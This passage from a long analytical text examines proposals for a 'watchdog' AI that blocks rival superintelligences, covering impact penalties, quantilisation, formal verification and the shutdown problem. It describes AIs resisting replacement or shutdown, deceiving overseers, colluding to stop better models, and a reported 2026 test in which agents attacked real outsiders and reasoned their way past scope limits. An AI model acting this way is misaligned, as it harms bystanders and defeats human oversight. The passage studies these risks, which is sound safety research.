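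The guarantee would have to be very reliable. If each upgrade independently has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals, those goals have about a 61% chance of surviving fifty upgrades and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. At 99.9% per upgrade, the chance of surviving a hundred is about 90%.

Goertzel sees no reason why an AI built to pursue certain goals would change them. This is roughly right for a perfectly rational agent, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it can be badly wrong for an agent that makes small mistakes. In their model, an agent can gain up to 1 unit of value at each step and values each future step at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1, so the most it can expect is 1/(1 − γ). If its choices can fall short of the best available one by ε, then after t steps of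 possible self-modification its expected loss from that point on can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum. The loss can grow this much because discounting makes a modification that will do great damage later look like a tiny mistake now.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss starts at 0.01% of the maximum and grows to 1.5% after 500 steps. By about step 920, the agent may lose everything. If an agent instead always chooses perfectly but has an error of the same size in its goals, its worst-case loss stays at 2% however long it runs.

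These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself freely and that nobody can correct, so a real watchdog AI might do much better. But they suggest that a good record over its first few hundred changes to itself would be weak evidence about its distant future. The AI Nanny's inhibition against rapid self-improvement would help. Goertzel accepts that the AI Nanny therefore can't make itself dramatically more intelligent.

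### Whether the watchdog AI would improve itself

Neyman assumes that the night watchman would improve itself if its mandate required it. Salib, a law professor, argues in a May 2024 paper that an AI able to improve itself may have good reasons not to, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten the original for the same reasons it would threaten people.

The economist Joshua Gans made an earlier version of this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He models an economy in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. An AI that makes paperclips could gain power by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. But the second AI would be stronger and could take all the first one's resources, so the first AI leaves it switched off. The result depends on assuming that an AI can improve only by employing separate AIs.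 Gans leaves open whether an AI that rewrites itself could stay committed to its original goals.

Salib thinks the problem remains even then. An AI could give its improved version exactly the same training objective, but AIs often learn goals that differ from the objective. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. An upgraded watchdog AI might likewise learn a goal slightly different from its predecessor's.

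In this account, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk first, since most people can understand it, and to solve alignment last. An AI that developed in this order would stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. An AI that solved alignment before it could improve itself would not face this risk and could improve as far as possible.

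Some of the evidence is now old. Salib relied partly on GPT-4, which could explain the risk but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now help to develop their successors, as Patell and Guest point out, and progress hasn't levelled off. But the argument remains largely untested, because it is about an AI that decides for itself, and people still set the direction of that work.

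Neyman assumes that developers have basically solved alignment, but whether the objection applies to the night watchman depends largely on how far their methods extend. If the methods also work on systems more capable than the night watchman, it can upgrade safely and the objection disappears. If they work only on systems that people can still check, a night watchman that understood this would have reason to refuse the upgrade. The ceiling would then stop rising, although some countries may have accepted the mandate only because it promised a rising ceiling. Those countries would have trouble telling whether the night watchman was being prudent or trying to stay in charge.

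The same caution would suit the AI Nanny for most of its term, since its makers don't want it to improve quickly. But it might also make the AI Nanny reluctant to hand over control to a more intelligent successor.

The wording of the mandate could affect how strongly the AI resists an upgrade. Salib expects AIs to learn goals that refer to themselves, such as bending as much metal as possible *themselves*, which makes a copy with the same goal a competitor. A duty to protect the night watchman could likewise make a replacement a competitor if the AI takes "the night watchman" to mean one particular system. A duty to keep some authorised guard in place would give the AI less reason to resist replacement.

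If Salib is right, a watchdog AI may also be less necessary, because rival AIs would be less likely to start improving themselves without limit. People could still make them more capable directly, though. He suggests that cautious AIs might work together to prevent people from building better ones, partly because people tend to switch off obsolete models. These AIs would then be acting as unauthorised watchdogs, limiting AI capabilities to their own level for their own benefit.

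### Four hard cases

Suppose a group of hospitals trains an AI to design cancer drugs, and tests put it slightly above the ceiling. The AI Nanny has duties to help end disease and to block technologies that threaten its task, so it would probably stop the project and look for the drugs itself. That would leave people more dependent on it. Neyman's night watchman could audit the medical AI and let it run, so its mandate handles this case better if the audits are reliable.

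A more precise ceiling, set on general ability, might avoid the problem because it would allow a narrow drug-design program. Salib notes that chess engines and protein-folding programs became superhuman in their own fields without becoming generally capable. But a drug-design program that can also plan experiments and order materials is less narrow. Patell and Guest warn that dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ones, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. It may be hard to remove an AI's ability to design pathogens without also weakening its ability to design treatments.

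Suppose next that a mathematician discovers a much cheaper way to train AI and wants to publish it. Neyman's mandate concerns training runs, so read literally, it allows publication because nobody has trained anything yet. But if the method would let people train a superintelligence on home computers, the night watchman would have to suppress the paper, monitor every home computer, or accept that it may miss a rival. The AI Nanny must prevent the *development* of threatening technologies, and that could easily include developing the theory behind them.

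A ban on research that makes AI more capable could defeat the purpose of the delay. Goertzel wants an AI Nanny to give people time to learn how to create a safe superintelligence. But Salib argues that the search for ways to align capable AI will probably turn up many ways to make AI more capable without aligning it. A watchdog AI that blocked all research leading to such methods would block much alignment research too. It could allow this research in monitored laboratories, but it would then decide which scientific ideas the rest of the world may see.

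A state's missile shield might seem easier to allow, because it can't attack anyone. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which Drexler described in 1987: weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack, for example by letting them fire only in response to aggression. If engineers could build them, countries could defend themselves without threatening one another. But aggression is hard to define in terms of signals that a machine can recognise.

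Even a perfect active shield would be a problem for a watchdog AI. The night watchman keeps the peace because it can destroy an aggressor's weapons, and a shield that stops foreign missiles may also stop the night watchman. The state behind the shield could then train a rival superintelligence. Under either mandate, the watchdog AI would probably allow only shields it could get through. An enemy might get through the same way, so the shield would also protect the state less well against its neighbours.

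Finally, suppose that after twenty years nearly every government wants to build a superintelligence that researchers have good reason to trust. Goertzel considers almost exactly this case, says that people would have to wait another 180 years, and recommends patience. Yet his list of goals calls for a handover *within* 200 years, which seems to allow an earlier one. The AI Nanny would have to decide which he meant. Its inhibition against actions that a strong majority opposes might help, but only if it counts continuing to block the new system as an action rather than as its normal job.

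Neyman's night watchman must prevent comparably powerful superintelligences that aren't aligned to it, and the mandate makes no exception for ones that everybody wants. To create one, people would have to amend the mandate or convince the night watchman that the newcomer would respect its rules. Neyman says the night watchman shouldn't prevent countries from forming a world government without coercion, so he would presumably also want it to accept a freely chosen successor. Writing this into the mandate would be safer than relying on the night watchman to infer it.

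### How self-protection widens a mandate

Both mandates require the AI to protect its own ability to do its job. Some such requirement is hard to avoid, because the AI can't protect anyone if anyone can disable it. But this requirement can turn a narrow mandate into a very broad one.

An AI whose only task is to stop rival superintelligences has to find them, so it has a reason to oppose strong encryption and buildings that its sensors can't see into. It needs electricity and chips, so it has a reason to guard power stations and chip factories, and perhaps to intervene in a strike or war that threatens them. If the limit on its capabilities rises, it also needs money and computers to stay ahead, and earning them might make it the largest business on Earth. Since people could vote to dismantle it, it also has a reason to watch political movements. The AI can do all of this without changing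 its goals, and each step is a response to a real threat.

Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with inventions. Suppose the United States guaranteed that its AI would never help to destroy another country. People might still destroy one using technologies that the AI had helped to invent. The guarantee might have to stop the AI from contributing to any such technology. That could rule out a great deal of useful science, which they think might be too much to give up.

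The danger is greater with Goertzel's wording, because the goals the AI Nanny must protect include its welfare duties. It could block a technology unrelated to AI if that technology might interfere with the supply of housing or food. The inhibition against unpopular actions gives minorities little protection. If the AI Nanny banned a private communications network that a few million people relied on, most of the world might not object.

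The people who draft a mandate could limit the AI's duty to protect itself by listing the threats it covers, such as attacks on its hardware, stolen passwords and rival superintelligences. They could also rank this duty below the list of things the AI must leave alone. A watchdog AI with these limits would sometimes lose to an opponent it could have stopped by ignoring the limits. Its builders would have to accept some chance of this, because an AI that tries to make its own failure as unlikely as possible can always find another precaution.

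## Limiting what the system does beyond its task

A watchdog AI needs a reason to stop taking precautions, and neither a short mandate nor a modest-sounding goal provides one. For example, an AI with the goal of making a car pink would keep guarding the car after painting it.

Suppose the AI scores 1 if no rival superintelligence ever appears and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is its probability of success. Suppose ordinary monitoring leaves a 1% chance of failure, and each extra precaution, such as a new network of sensors or a ban on some type of chip, halves the remaining chance. The first extra precaution raises the expected score from 0.99 to 0.995. The tenth adds only about 0.00001, but the AI has no reason to skip it because nothing else affects the score.

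The maximum score of 1 limits the outcome but not the effort the AI puts into making that outcome more likely. The AI could stop only if it were certain of success, and it can hardly ever be certain that something will never happen. Nobody can check that there is no hidden data centre anywhere on Earth and never will be, the way a doctor can check whether a patient has recovered. People also react to restrictions, so each precaution may create opponents who then become a reason for the next one.

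Penalizing the AI for effort helps in principle. If each precaution subtracts a millionth of a point from its score, the AI stops after thirteen, because the fourteenth would add less than that. But it is hard to decide what to penalize. If the penalty covers only money and electricity, the AI will still cut off a country's communications whenever doing so uses little of either.

### Time limits and "good enough" thresholds

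A time limit changes the goal to something like "no rival for the next fifty years". The AI then has no reason to hoard resources for use after the deadline, but every precaution within the fifty years still raises its score. Because nothing after the deadline counts, it also has no reason to preserve anything people will need later. For example, it would score very well by destroying every advanced chip factory and the firms that make the machines inside them.

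A much shorter time limit helps more. An AI that cares only about today has no reason to build a factory that will only be useful in ten years, but it also has no reason to stop a training run that will finish next month. The limit therefore has to extend as far ahead as the danger, unless the builders define the goal by what the AI can observe now, for example "no unlicensed training run is under way today". That goal is better, but it still gives the AI a reason to make as sure as it can by midnight that no such run is under way.

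A "good enough" threshold lets the AI accept any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success, instead of maximizing that chance. But it doesn't require the AI to choose a moderate plan. A worldwide dictatorship would also meet the threshold, and an AI that is indifferent among acceptable plans might choose it. A high threshold can even rule out moderate plans. If inspections work 95% of the time and destroying the chip industry works 99.5% of the time, an AI that needs 99% has to destroy the industry.

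MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises work by the researcher Jessica Taylor, raises another objection. A system that aims only for a good-enough result could build a second AI that pursues the best possible result, because that is a very effective way to reach its own goal.

### Giving the system tasks instead of a standing goal

Builders could avoid the problem by making the watchdog a task AI, which has no lasting goal. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post by Mateusz from early 2025, describes Drexler's concept of an AI service, which delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

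For a watchdog, one job might be to compare this month's satellite images with a register of licensed data centres and list any large site missing from it. The next might be to estimate how many chips one of those sites contains. A third, once officials approve it, might be to cut the site's power. Each job has a budget, a deadline and a result that people can check, and no part of the system gains anything from preventing rivals for ever.

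This brings back the weakness of any task AI, which is that whoever gives the orders controls it. A budget also limits how many resources the AI uses but not how it uses them. An AI ordered to close one site by Friday could blackmail the site's manager by email and use almost none of its budget.

A more cautious version would only give advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a critic of MIRI's expectations, proposed "tool AI", which calculates which action would best serve a purpose and displays the answer, as a map application does with a route. A person then decides whether to act. Mateusz lists three problems. Systems that act for themselves are often more useful, so the people in charge have an incentive to bend the advice-only rule. The rule is vague enough that they can obey its wording and ignore its purpose. And a sufficiently capable AI that pursues its user's goals has a reason to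 make itself less like a tool. The incentive to bend the rule would be especially strong for a watchdog AI, because a rival might finish its work while an official is still reading the recommendation.

Builders can also limit what the system thinks about. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI barred from modelling human minds in any great detail but still able to design molecular machines. Such an AI would have trouble manipulating anyone. It would probably also be bad at finding hidden AI projects, because the people running them would be trying to deceive it, and it would have to anticipate them without modelling their thinking in much detail.

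Arbital treats the choice of task as the central question about limited AI. The aim is to find a pivotal act for which an AI that does this, and not certain other things, would be much safer to build. Preventing all rival AIs is an awkward choice because it involves physical force, computer security, and predicting human behaviour all at once.

### Penalties on side effects

A side-effect penalty lowers the AI's score according to how much it changes the world beyond its task. The AI then maximises its probability of success minus λ (lambda) times its impact, where λ is the weight the builders give to impact.

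Suppose the AI has three options. Doing nothing gives a 60% chance of avoiding a rival and has no impact. Inspections raise the chance to 95%, with an impact of 2. Destroying the chip industry raises it to 99.5%, with an impact of 40. If λ, the penalty per unit of impact, is 0.01, inspections score 0.93, doing nothing scores 0.60, and destruction scores 0.595, so the AI inspects. It makes the same choice for any λ between about 0.0012 and 0.175. If λ is lower, it destroys the industry, and if λ is higher, it does nothing. This wide range is encouraging because the builders don't have to choose λ precisely.

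Limiting a system's impact requires measuring that impact correctly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attempts this with a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its own. Seizing a power station would make an agent much better able to pursue almost any goal, so the penalty would be large even if nobody had listed power stations as off limits.

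This kind of penalty suits a robot that tidies a room much better than a system meant to block AI development. A system that can stop every AI project on Earth can also do many other things, so a strong penalty on such broad power would prevent it from doing its job. The builders could give the AI its powers first and penalise only further gains. That might keep it from becoming more powerful, but they would already have accepted most of the danger.

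Choosing a baseline is also hard. If the AI measures its impact against a world in which it does nothing, its largest effect may be that no one builds another superintelligence, which is what its builders want. They could exempt that effect from the penalty, but then they have to decide which of its consequences to exempt as well. If a company goes bankrupt because the AI has blocked its main product, the bankruptcy could count as part of the task or as a side effect.

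An impact penalty can also reward concealment. If public alarm counts as impact, an AI that stops a project secretly scores better than one that announces what it did and lets people object.

### Quantilisation

Taylor's alternative, quantilisation, doesn't require anyone to say what the harmful side effects are. It limits how far the AI can depart from ordinary behaviour:

1. The builders choose a distribution of ordinary actions, for example everything a human official might do in the same position, weighted by how likely each action is.
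2. The AI ranks those actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
3. It keeps only the best fraction, q, of the distribution.
4. It chooses at random from that fraction, keeping the original weights.

With q at 1%, the AI acts as an official would on their best day in a hundred, as judged by the goal. It is unlikely to choose strange or extreme plans, because people rarely carry them out.

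The guarantee follows from the last two steps, because discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the ordinary actions. If ordinary actions cause a catastrophe one time in a million and q is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better at the goal.

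An AI that picks the best action has no such protection. *when to use quantilization* explains that if a strategy puts much more weight on some action than people do, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. A penalty for unusual actions doesn't solve this, because the AI still tends to settle on a single action.

A watchdog AI is a difficult case because it would have to stop every rival in the world, which officials don't do even when they do their jobs well. If one ordinary action in a million would achieve this, and the rate of catastrophe is still one in a million, success would be as rare as catastrophe.

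| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of choosing the action that stops all rivals | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | Certain | 100%, which is no guarantee |

At q = 1%, the system is safe but almost always fails at its task. To make it succeed, the builders have to lower q to one in a million, and the bound then allows a probability of catastrophe as high as 100%.

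The true danger could be far lower than the bound. It depends on how rare catastrophic actions are compared with successful ones. If ordinary people caused a catastrophe only once in a billion actions, the builders could set q at one in a million and the bound would still be 0.1%. But they could hardly establish such a low rate by watching people. Catastrophic and successful actions also probably overlap, since a plan powerful enough to stop every AI project could also go very badly.

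Repeated decisions make this worse, and a watchdog AI makes choices every day. If it keeps the best half of its options at each of twenty steps, it can make a particular sequence of steps about a million times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty at each step. That works when harms add up, but a takeover might consist of many steps that are harmless separately, such as buying chips, hiring guards and installing cameras.

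The choice of which actions count as ordinary matters as much as q. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser (an AI that uses this method) won't hand its work to a more extreme AI if doing so would be highly unusual under the distribution. But if the distribution is based on what an AI company's staff do, building a more capable AI would count as ordinary. Choosing evenly from all possible actions would be no safer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that such quantilisers still tend, for most goals, to favour the larger set of outcomes, and having power usually keeps more outcomes open.

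*when to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee covers hidden harms but not the loss of hidden benefits. Ordinary behaviour may have rare, enormous benefits that nobody has noticed, and a quantiliser could stop producing them. If hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. The post leaves open whether the method suits any realistic pivotal task, and says experiments are needed to find out.

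Quantilisation may still be useful for part of the job. MIRI mentions a "targeted-impact" version, which has to be cautious only within a chosen domain. A watchdog AI might be free to do anything to the chips in an illegal data centre but have to treat the people inside as an ordinary official would.

### Whether any weak system could stop the others

A passively safe system can't do much damage even if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that no such system is strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. If he is right, that would explain why the numbers are so bad.

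Yudkowsky starts from the point that one laboratory's restraint doesn't stop the others. To stop them, the laboratory would need an AI that can do something people can't, since otherwise people could do it now. But an AI that can invent a way to disable every advanced chip in the world, against opposition, has abilities that are useful for much else. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A pivotal AI would therefore be safe only because its design keeps working, as a nuclear reactor is.

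Arbital describes a hypothetical AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only prove theorems people chose in advance. Software checks each proof and then deletes it, so the AI can't hide a message in it. Such a system would be about as safe as an AI can be, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable.

The claim rests partly on the fact that many people have tried to name a weak pivotal act, and Yudkowsky finds none of their suggestions convincing. This is some evidence, but mostly about acts that a single developer could carry out with one AI.

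It also doesn't seem to follow from "people could do it without the AI" that "they could do it now." Governments leave many feasible projects undone because the projects are too expensive or because nobody trusts the results. A modest AI that made inspections cheap and hard to cheat would give states no new power in principle, but it might make them willing to use the power they have. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the other parties don't want to be stopped, and a better inspection tool won't change that. So the claim is strong against a laboratory that hopes to act alone with a weak system, but weaker against a plan the major powers already support.

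### A safe middle range of capabilities

Mateusz challenges the idea that usefulness and danger rise together. An AI's abilities vary along many dimensions, and the danger comes from certain combinations of them. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are superhuman in one field and deliberately poor in others, making them capable enough to be useful but not to escape all control.

One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. It has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Someone else checks every experiment for safety beforehand. The builders specify how large the system's effects can be, and how easily people can interrupt them, inside and outside the laboratory.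 The less certain the builders are about the size of the effects, the more they need to be able to interrupt them.

In a more playful example, developers train a scientist AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI translates the scientist AI's answers into English only if they concern medicine. The scientist AI would find it hard to talk anyone into releasing it, and if it escaped, any Sumerian on the internet outside the study of ancient texts would be suspicious.

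Mateusz asks how large and how stable the safe range is, but does not claim to have shown that it exists. A system could leave the range by learning, or because somebody connects it to other software.

The best evidence for the safe range is that narrow systems such as protein-folding programs already do valuable work without endangering anyone. Mateusz also relies on the uneven abilities of general models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. That evidence is much weaker now, because general models have since improved across many fields.

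Even if the argument is right about medicine, it does little to support a watchdog AI. Mateusz defines a high-risk domain as one in which the abilities that do good are hard to separate from those that do unacceptable damage. Finding and stopping determined developers seems a clear case. The watchdog needs computer security skills to get into their systems and some understanding of psychology to detect their lies, and these are the abilities that the laboratory assistant must not have.

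A commenter on the post argued that bounded systems make sense mainly as a means to a pivotal act, since other developers will build stronger ones. The reply was that the post is about systems too weak to need full corrigibility, and that the AI people already have may affect how they see the risks and benefits of developing more advanced AI. So the proposal might reduce demand for superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop anyone who still wanted to build it.

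### Checking plans against a formal specification

Another answer to Yudkowsky accepts a very capable AI and limits which of its plans anyone carries out. The best-known version is the Open Agency Architecture of David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad". It belongs to a family of proposals called "guaranteed safe AI", which Mateusz summarises. They have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including where nobody knows the probabilities.
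- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In Dalrymple's plan, many AIs somewhat short of AGI help people build a detailed simulation of the world. A more powerful AI then proposes courses of action, and people use one only if it meets certain requirements in the simulation. These requirements are coarse. They are meant to rule out catastrophes and respect some broad preferences, not to describe everything worth wanting.

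One important advantage of this check for a watchdog AI is that its protection doesn't depend on the AI's goals being right. The AI can search freely for ways to stop a rival, but a plan that causes a blackout in a hospital fails the check, however necessary the AI judges the blackout to be.

Dalrymple's proposal depends heavily on the model used to simulate the world. A proof that a plan is safe in the simulation doesn't cover effects the simulation leaves out. The AIs that help build the model might make mistakes or deliberately insert weaknesses, so Dalrymple wants them to write it in a language people have designed for this, which software can check. These checks catch inconsistencies, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

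The hardest thing for a watchdog AI to model is its opponents, because rival projects will study the builders' assumptions and look for a false one. The builders can require a safety proof that covers a wide range of possible human reactions. But the wider the range, the fewer plans will pass, and eventually the only provably safe plan may be to do nothing. No one knows how wide the range can be before that happens. The answer largely determines whether this approach could support a watchdog AI or only a system with a less contested job, such as running a power grid.

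### Whether current agents stay within scope

These remedies are mostly theoretical, but there is now evidence about what capable agents do when their task conflicts with their limits. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a security exercise in which each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

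In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

The test conditions made it more likely that the model would go out of scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the exercise with no apparent solution, and that the testers hadn't thought they needed to forbid social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

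Clearer instructions might help an AI that nobody told to leave strangers alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's analysis from October. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

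After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The model's reasons were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it usually treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it reasoned that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a legitimate exercise would never let it attack one. Every invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the attack proceed. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect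 that training rewarded conclusions that help finish the task.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
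| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mainly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might attempt it. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised alignment tests much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

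Such behaviour seems to be rare by everyday standards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's evaluations, training and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems, and no others as serious. But most of the transcripts searched probably gave the model no reason to break a rule.

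A watchdog AI would constantly have such reasons. It would be unable to stop some rival projects by permitted means, which is roughly the position the faulty exercise put Mythos 5 in. A watchdog that reasoned the same way might conclude that a hospital's computers were a front for a secret laboratory, because that would make it acceptable to shut them down. Its overseers might not notice. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Even at Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, a thousand cases like the test scenarios would produce about three serious breaches.

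But Mythos 5 is a general-purpose model, not one built to guard anything. It had written instructions and whatever restraint it learned in training, but no quantiliser and no verifier to reject a plan that involved fake accounts. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on a written mandate alone, but we can infer little from them about a system whose limits operate outside its own reasoning. Those limits would still need accurate facts, because a verifier that believed the AI's claim that the maintainer was simulated would have approved the attack.

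Developers could also reward a purpose-built system during training for reporting that it can't do a job within the rules. To test this, they would have to give it prevention tasks with no permitted solution, in a setting it can't tell from the real world, and count how often it reports that it can't do them. Such settings are becoming harder to build. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

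## Deciding whether people can correct or switch off the system

If tests can't show beforehand that a watchdog AI will keep to its limits, people will want a way to correct it once it is running. But rivals could use any such method to take over the system, and they will certainly try. The builders can prevent this by making the system impossible to correct, but then nobody can fix a mistake in its mandate.

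The forum post *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* describes a dilemma that applies to any aligned superintelligence. If its values are locked in, people have to solve the relevant problems of moral philosophy before they switch it on. If it is corrigible, the first person to get access could use it to take over the world. Locking in values is somewhat less daunting for a watchdog AI, because its makers have to get only its mandate right rather than all of ethics.

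### Comparing a faulty mandate with captured controls

The trade-off depends mostly on three probabilities: the chance f that the mandate has a catastrophic fault, the chance d that people notice the fault and repair it in time, and the chance c that somebody captures the controls. A system that nobody can correct has a risk of f. A correctable one has a risk of about f × (1 − d) + c. Making the system correctable therefore lowers the total risk roughly when f × d is greater than c.

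If f is 10% and d is 70%, the uncorrectable system has a 10% risk and the correctable one has a 3% risk plus c, so the two systems are equally risky when c is 7%. This assumes that capture and a faulty mandate would be equally bad. If capture would be twice as bad, the break-even value of c falls to 3.5%.

Correctability can't justify a capture risk greater than f, however good people are at repairs. This explains much of the disagreement. People who expect the mandate to be wrong want to keep the ability to correct the system, while people who trust the drafters more than they trust whoever might seize the controls want to prevent any changes to it.

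The cumulative risk of capture also grows with time. At 0.5% a year, it passes 7% in the fifteenth year and reaches 63% over the 200 years that Goertzel allows his AI Nanny. If most faults show up early, the builders could let people correct or switch off the system at first and remove that ability later. Goertzel wants people to get a feel for the AI Nanny before giving it too much power, which would fit such a plan. But a mandate that works well for twenty years can become faulty when technology changes, and by then nobody could repair it.

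A 70% chance of timely repair may be optimistic. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, describes exercises in which models got past human overseers partly because the overseers had become trusting and stopped paying attention. Thirty years without an incident would probably make a watchdog AI's overseers even more trusting. An off switch is useless if nobody realises it should be pressed, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Arnold and Scheutz's argument that detecting misbehaviour early is an essential part of corrigibility.

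### The shutdown problem

The comparison assumes that builders can make a superintelligence correctable if they want to. That may be difficult, because an AI that values its task has a reason to protect itself from its off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a small mathematical problem. An AI acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI sees which and acts again. The programmers want to give it a goal that makes it:

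- shut down if they press the button;
- not try to prevent them from pressing it;
- not try to get them to press it;
- build other machines and AIs only if those obey the button too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the AI one score for its normal work and another for shutting down on request. Suppose a watchdog AI would score 100 points for guarding the world and 20 for shutting down, and the chance that officials will press the button is 10%. Its expected score is 92. If deceiving the officials would cut that chance to 1% but lose the AI 3 points from its normal work, its expected score would rise to about 96, so it deceives them. Raising the shutdown score to 300 creates the opposite problem. The AI then scores more if the officials press the button, so it may do something terrible to make sure they do.

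With a shutdown score of exactly 100, the AI has no reason to interfere. But the right number changes whenever the AI's prospects change. "Utility indifference", a technique from Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting it. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives its shutdown score plus a correction, K:

K = (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does)

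The AI then expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any points to change the chance of a press. After a press, K is fixed, and the AI can do no better than shut down properly.

Soares and colleagues prove that this works in their model, but also that it doesn't lead the AI to make the machines it builds obey the button. If the AI builds a fleet of drones, it won't sacrifice anything to make them shut down when the button is pressed. Drones that kept flying would lower its shutdown score, but K would rise by the same amount to compensate. If officials switched off a watchdog AI's central computer, its enforcement machines might therefore carry on.

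Utility indifference can also reward the AI for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which gives the AI 10 points, and the correction gives it the same 10 points when the button is pressed. A watchdog AI designed this way might arrange to be switched off whenever a rival got past it, which is when people would need it most.

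Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but they find the problem with successors harder. Telling the AI to preserve its button above all else could lead it to use vast resources checking that the button still works. Penalising deception doesn't remove the motive to deceive, so the AI would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover.

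"Shut down" is also hard to define. An AI that is putting up a building can't just drop whatever its cranes are holding. A watchdog AI would have to leave confiscated chips and suspended training runs with someone, and its builders would have to decide who should get them.

Later work confirmed that these solutions are fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an AI with a naive version of indifference may still avoid situations in which people could press the button, or turn itself into an agent without a button.

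### Whether the theory applies to real systems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the later theorems prove less than they seem to. One of them, by Elliott Thornley, has six conditions. If an agent meets them all and prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

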